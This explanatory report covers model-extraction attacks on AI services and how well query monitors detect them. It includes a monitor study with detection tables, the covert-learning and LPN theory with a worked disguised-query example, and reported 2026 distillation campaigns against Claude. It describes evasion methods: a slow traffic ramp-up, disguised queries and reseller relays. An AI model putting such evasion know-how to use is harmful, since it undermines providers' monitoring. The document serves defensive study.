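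Khilar developed the monitor on a million messages that real people sent to a chatbot, treating each internet address as an account. The final test used 17 later weeks that Khilar had not used to design the monitor. In each week, Khilar replaced 50 of the accounts with accounts working together. The table shows how often the best version of the monitor caught them, with false alarms in 1.9% of tests.

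| What the accounts sent | Caught |
|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a training collection | 100% |
| Half such questions, half ordinary messages | 57% |
| Real users' messages, chosen to include more mathematics | 4% |
| Real users' messages, chosen at random | 0% |
| A standard mathematics test, run by an honest team from ten accounts | 100% |

The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, so it can't tell an attacker from a customer who is evaluating the model. The test was also easier than real life, because the attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that caught attacks without too many false alarms. An attacker could increase the traffic slowly while the monitor was still learning what was normal, which cut detection from 98% to 32%.

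Avoiding detection made the queries less useful, but only for training a model that lacked mathematical skill. Khilar trained one such small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 queries, the openly mathematical campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, and the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. Another small model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and disguised queries worked as well as open ones. Khilar used only two training runs for each campaign in the main comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

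There is also a limit that no monitor of this kind can exceed. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of honest customers behaves exactly as the attacker's accounts would. A monitor that catches the attack with probability β will also flag that honest group with probability β, which produces false alarms in at least πβ of all weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

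β ≤ α / π.

With α at 1% and such a group present in one week in five, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attacks.

### Covert learning

This limit applies only if the attacker's queries really do match honest ones. Canetti and Karchmer proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can design queries that look random to every efficient observer and still learn from the answers. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, consider a learner who sends chosen inputs to an unknown function while an observer records every query and answer. The learner tries to find a good approximation h from some class of functions H. If L(h) is the share of inputs that h gets wrong, a covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

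- **Completeness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds an h whose error L(h) is within ε of the lowest error in H.
- **Privacy:** an efficient program that sees only random inputs and their answers can produce a fake record of queries and answers, and no efficient observer can tell it from the real one.

The observer therefore learns no more than it would from random examples. This is worthwhile only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

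The proof relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are 1. With correct answers for enough random strings, anyone can find the secret positions by solving linear equations. In LPN, some answers are randomly wrong, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can then find the secret positions or even tell the answers from random bits.

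Canetti and Karchmer use this noise to disguise queries. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third of four, and the attacker wants to know whether the first position matters. Querying 1000 directly would show the observer what the attacker is testing, so the attacker disguises it by combining it with two random examples. Combining two strings means writing 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1.

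| String | Answer | How the attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 1 | Random example |
| 1101 | 1 | Random example |
| 1011 | 0 | Combines the two examples and their answers, without a query |
| 0010 | 1 | Combines 1011 with 1000, flips the last bit, and sends the result |
| 1000 | 1 | Combines the last two answers |

The attacker gets the correct answer without ever sending 1000. The flipped bit stops the observer from undoing the disguise with linear equations. Here it fell on a position that doesn't affect the function's output, but on the third position it would have made the answer wrong. The attacker therefore repeats the process with fresh disguises and combines the results. An observer could try every possibility with four bits, but undoing the disguise for long strings would amount to solving LPN.

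Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions if LPN is hard at a low noise rate. They also proved it for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, as long as the tree's size grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs. The decision-tree result needs the stronger assumption that LPN is hard even for algorithms whose running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than exponentially.

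*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. Karchmer proved that, if the stronger learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for models equivalent to polynomial-size decision trees can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness.

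Take the simple case where honest clients send random inputs, and suppose a monitor lets 99% of these clients through. If it let through noticeably fewer covert learners, it could efficiently tell disguised queries from random ones, which the LPN assumption rules out. So it must let through about 99% of covert learners too.

### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

The theorems do not show that anyone can secretly copy the neural networks that companies sell access to. In the decision-tree result, the disguised queries look like uniformly random strings of bits. A customer who sent thousands of random patterns to a photo-labelling service would stand out from those sending photographs. Karchmer extended the method to inputs in which each feature varies independently of the others, but only for functions that depend on very few features. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are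 strongly related, as are neighbouring words in a text, so the extension doesn't cover photographs or text.

The copy might also be poor. Canetti and Karchmer's method finds a model almost as accurate as the best polynomial-size decision tree, whatever the target is. If no tree of that size approximates a large neural network well, the attacker gets a bad copy of the network, however well hidden the queries are.

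The theorems also don't cover defences that go beyond inspecting queries, such as distorting answers, charging more or checking who the customers are. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory isn't yet enough to determine how hard a model is to extract under different constraints.

A related paper, *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023), shows how to divide queries among k servers so that any k − 1 of them, working together, learn no more than they would from random examples. The method works for functions made up of a small number of parities. The idea is relevant to models that companies sell through several cloud platforms, where no single platform may have a full record of the queries.

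### The campaigns that companies have reported

The 2026 campaigns against language models were much less subtle. In February, Anthropic alleged that the three Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Khilar summarises two more cases from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | What linked the accounts or identified the source |
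|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not published | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not published | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |
| Largest reported by September | over 151 million in three months | over 3,500 | One fixed prompt in every account |
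| Relay of customers' requests | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | not given by Khilar |

To attribute the February campaigns, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Karchmer's theorem doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because it concerns only defences that analyse queries. Anthropic also used the content of queries. It describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

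Anthropic detected the attackers after they had collected a great deal of data. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the total still passed 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic gives only totals, so outsiders can't tell how many exchanges came before the first alarm or how much the exchanges improved the laboratories' models.

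Khilar cites two other reports of the same problem. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts, and a joint US government advisory describes large campaigns that automatically switch to another route when they lose access.

The relay, in which a reseller can forward its customers' requests and keep the answers as training data, is the hardest of these cases to detect from queries. The 5,380 accounts averaged about six requests a day each, compared with roughly 480 a day in the 151-million campaign. If the forwarded requests match those of other customers, the α/π limit applies in full. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, and mixing many people's conversations in one account might still expose a reseller.

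### The campaigns that nobody reported

Like Anthropic's reports of other misuse, these reports cover only detected campaigns. The reported attackers shared payment methods, left identifying metadata or used the same prompt in thousands of accounts. A more careful attacker would avoid all three and be less likely to appear in a report.

A company looking for campaigns the size of MiniMax's is especially likely to miss small ones. A laboratory that wants to improve a general language model may need millions of answers, but someone who wants to practise attacking one image classifier may need only thousands. At Google's 2019 price, the 6,680 queries used to copy the traffic-sign classifier would cost about $10.

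A provider could estimate part of its detection rate by running test campaigns through ordinary accounts without telling its monitoring team. Khilar did something similar by planting campaigns in recorded traffic. Because the provider would know exactly how many campaigns the traffic contained, it could measure how often it catches the methods its testers thought of.
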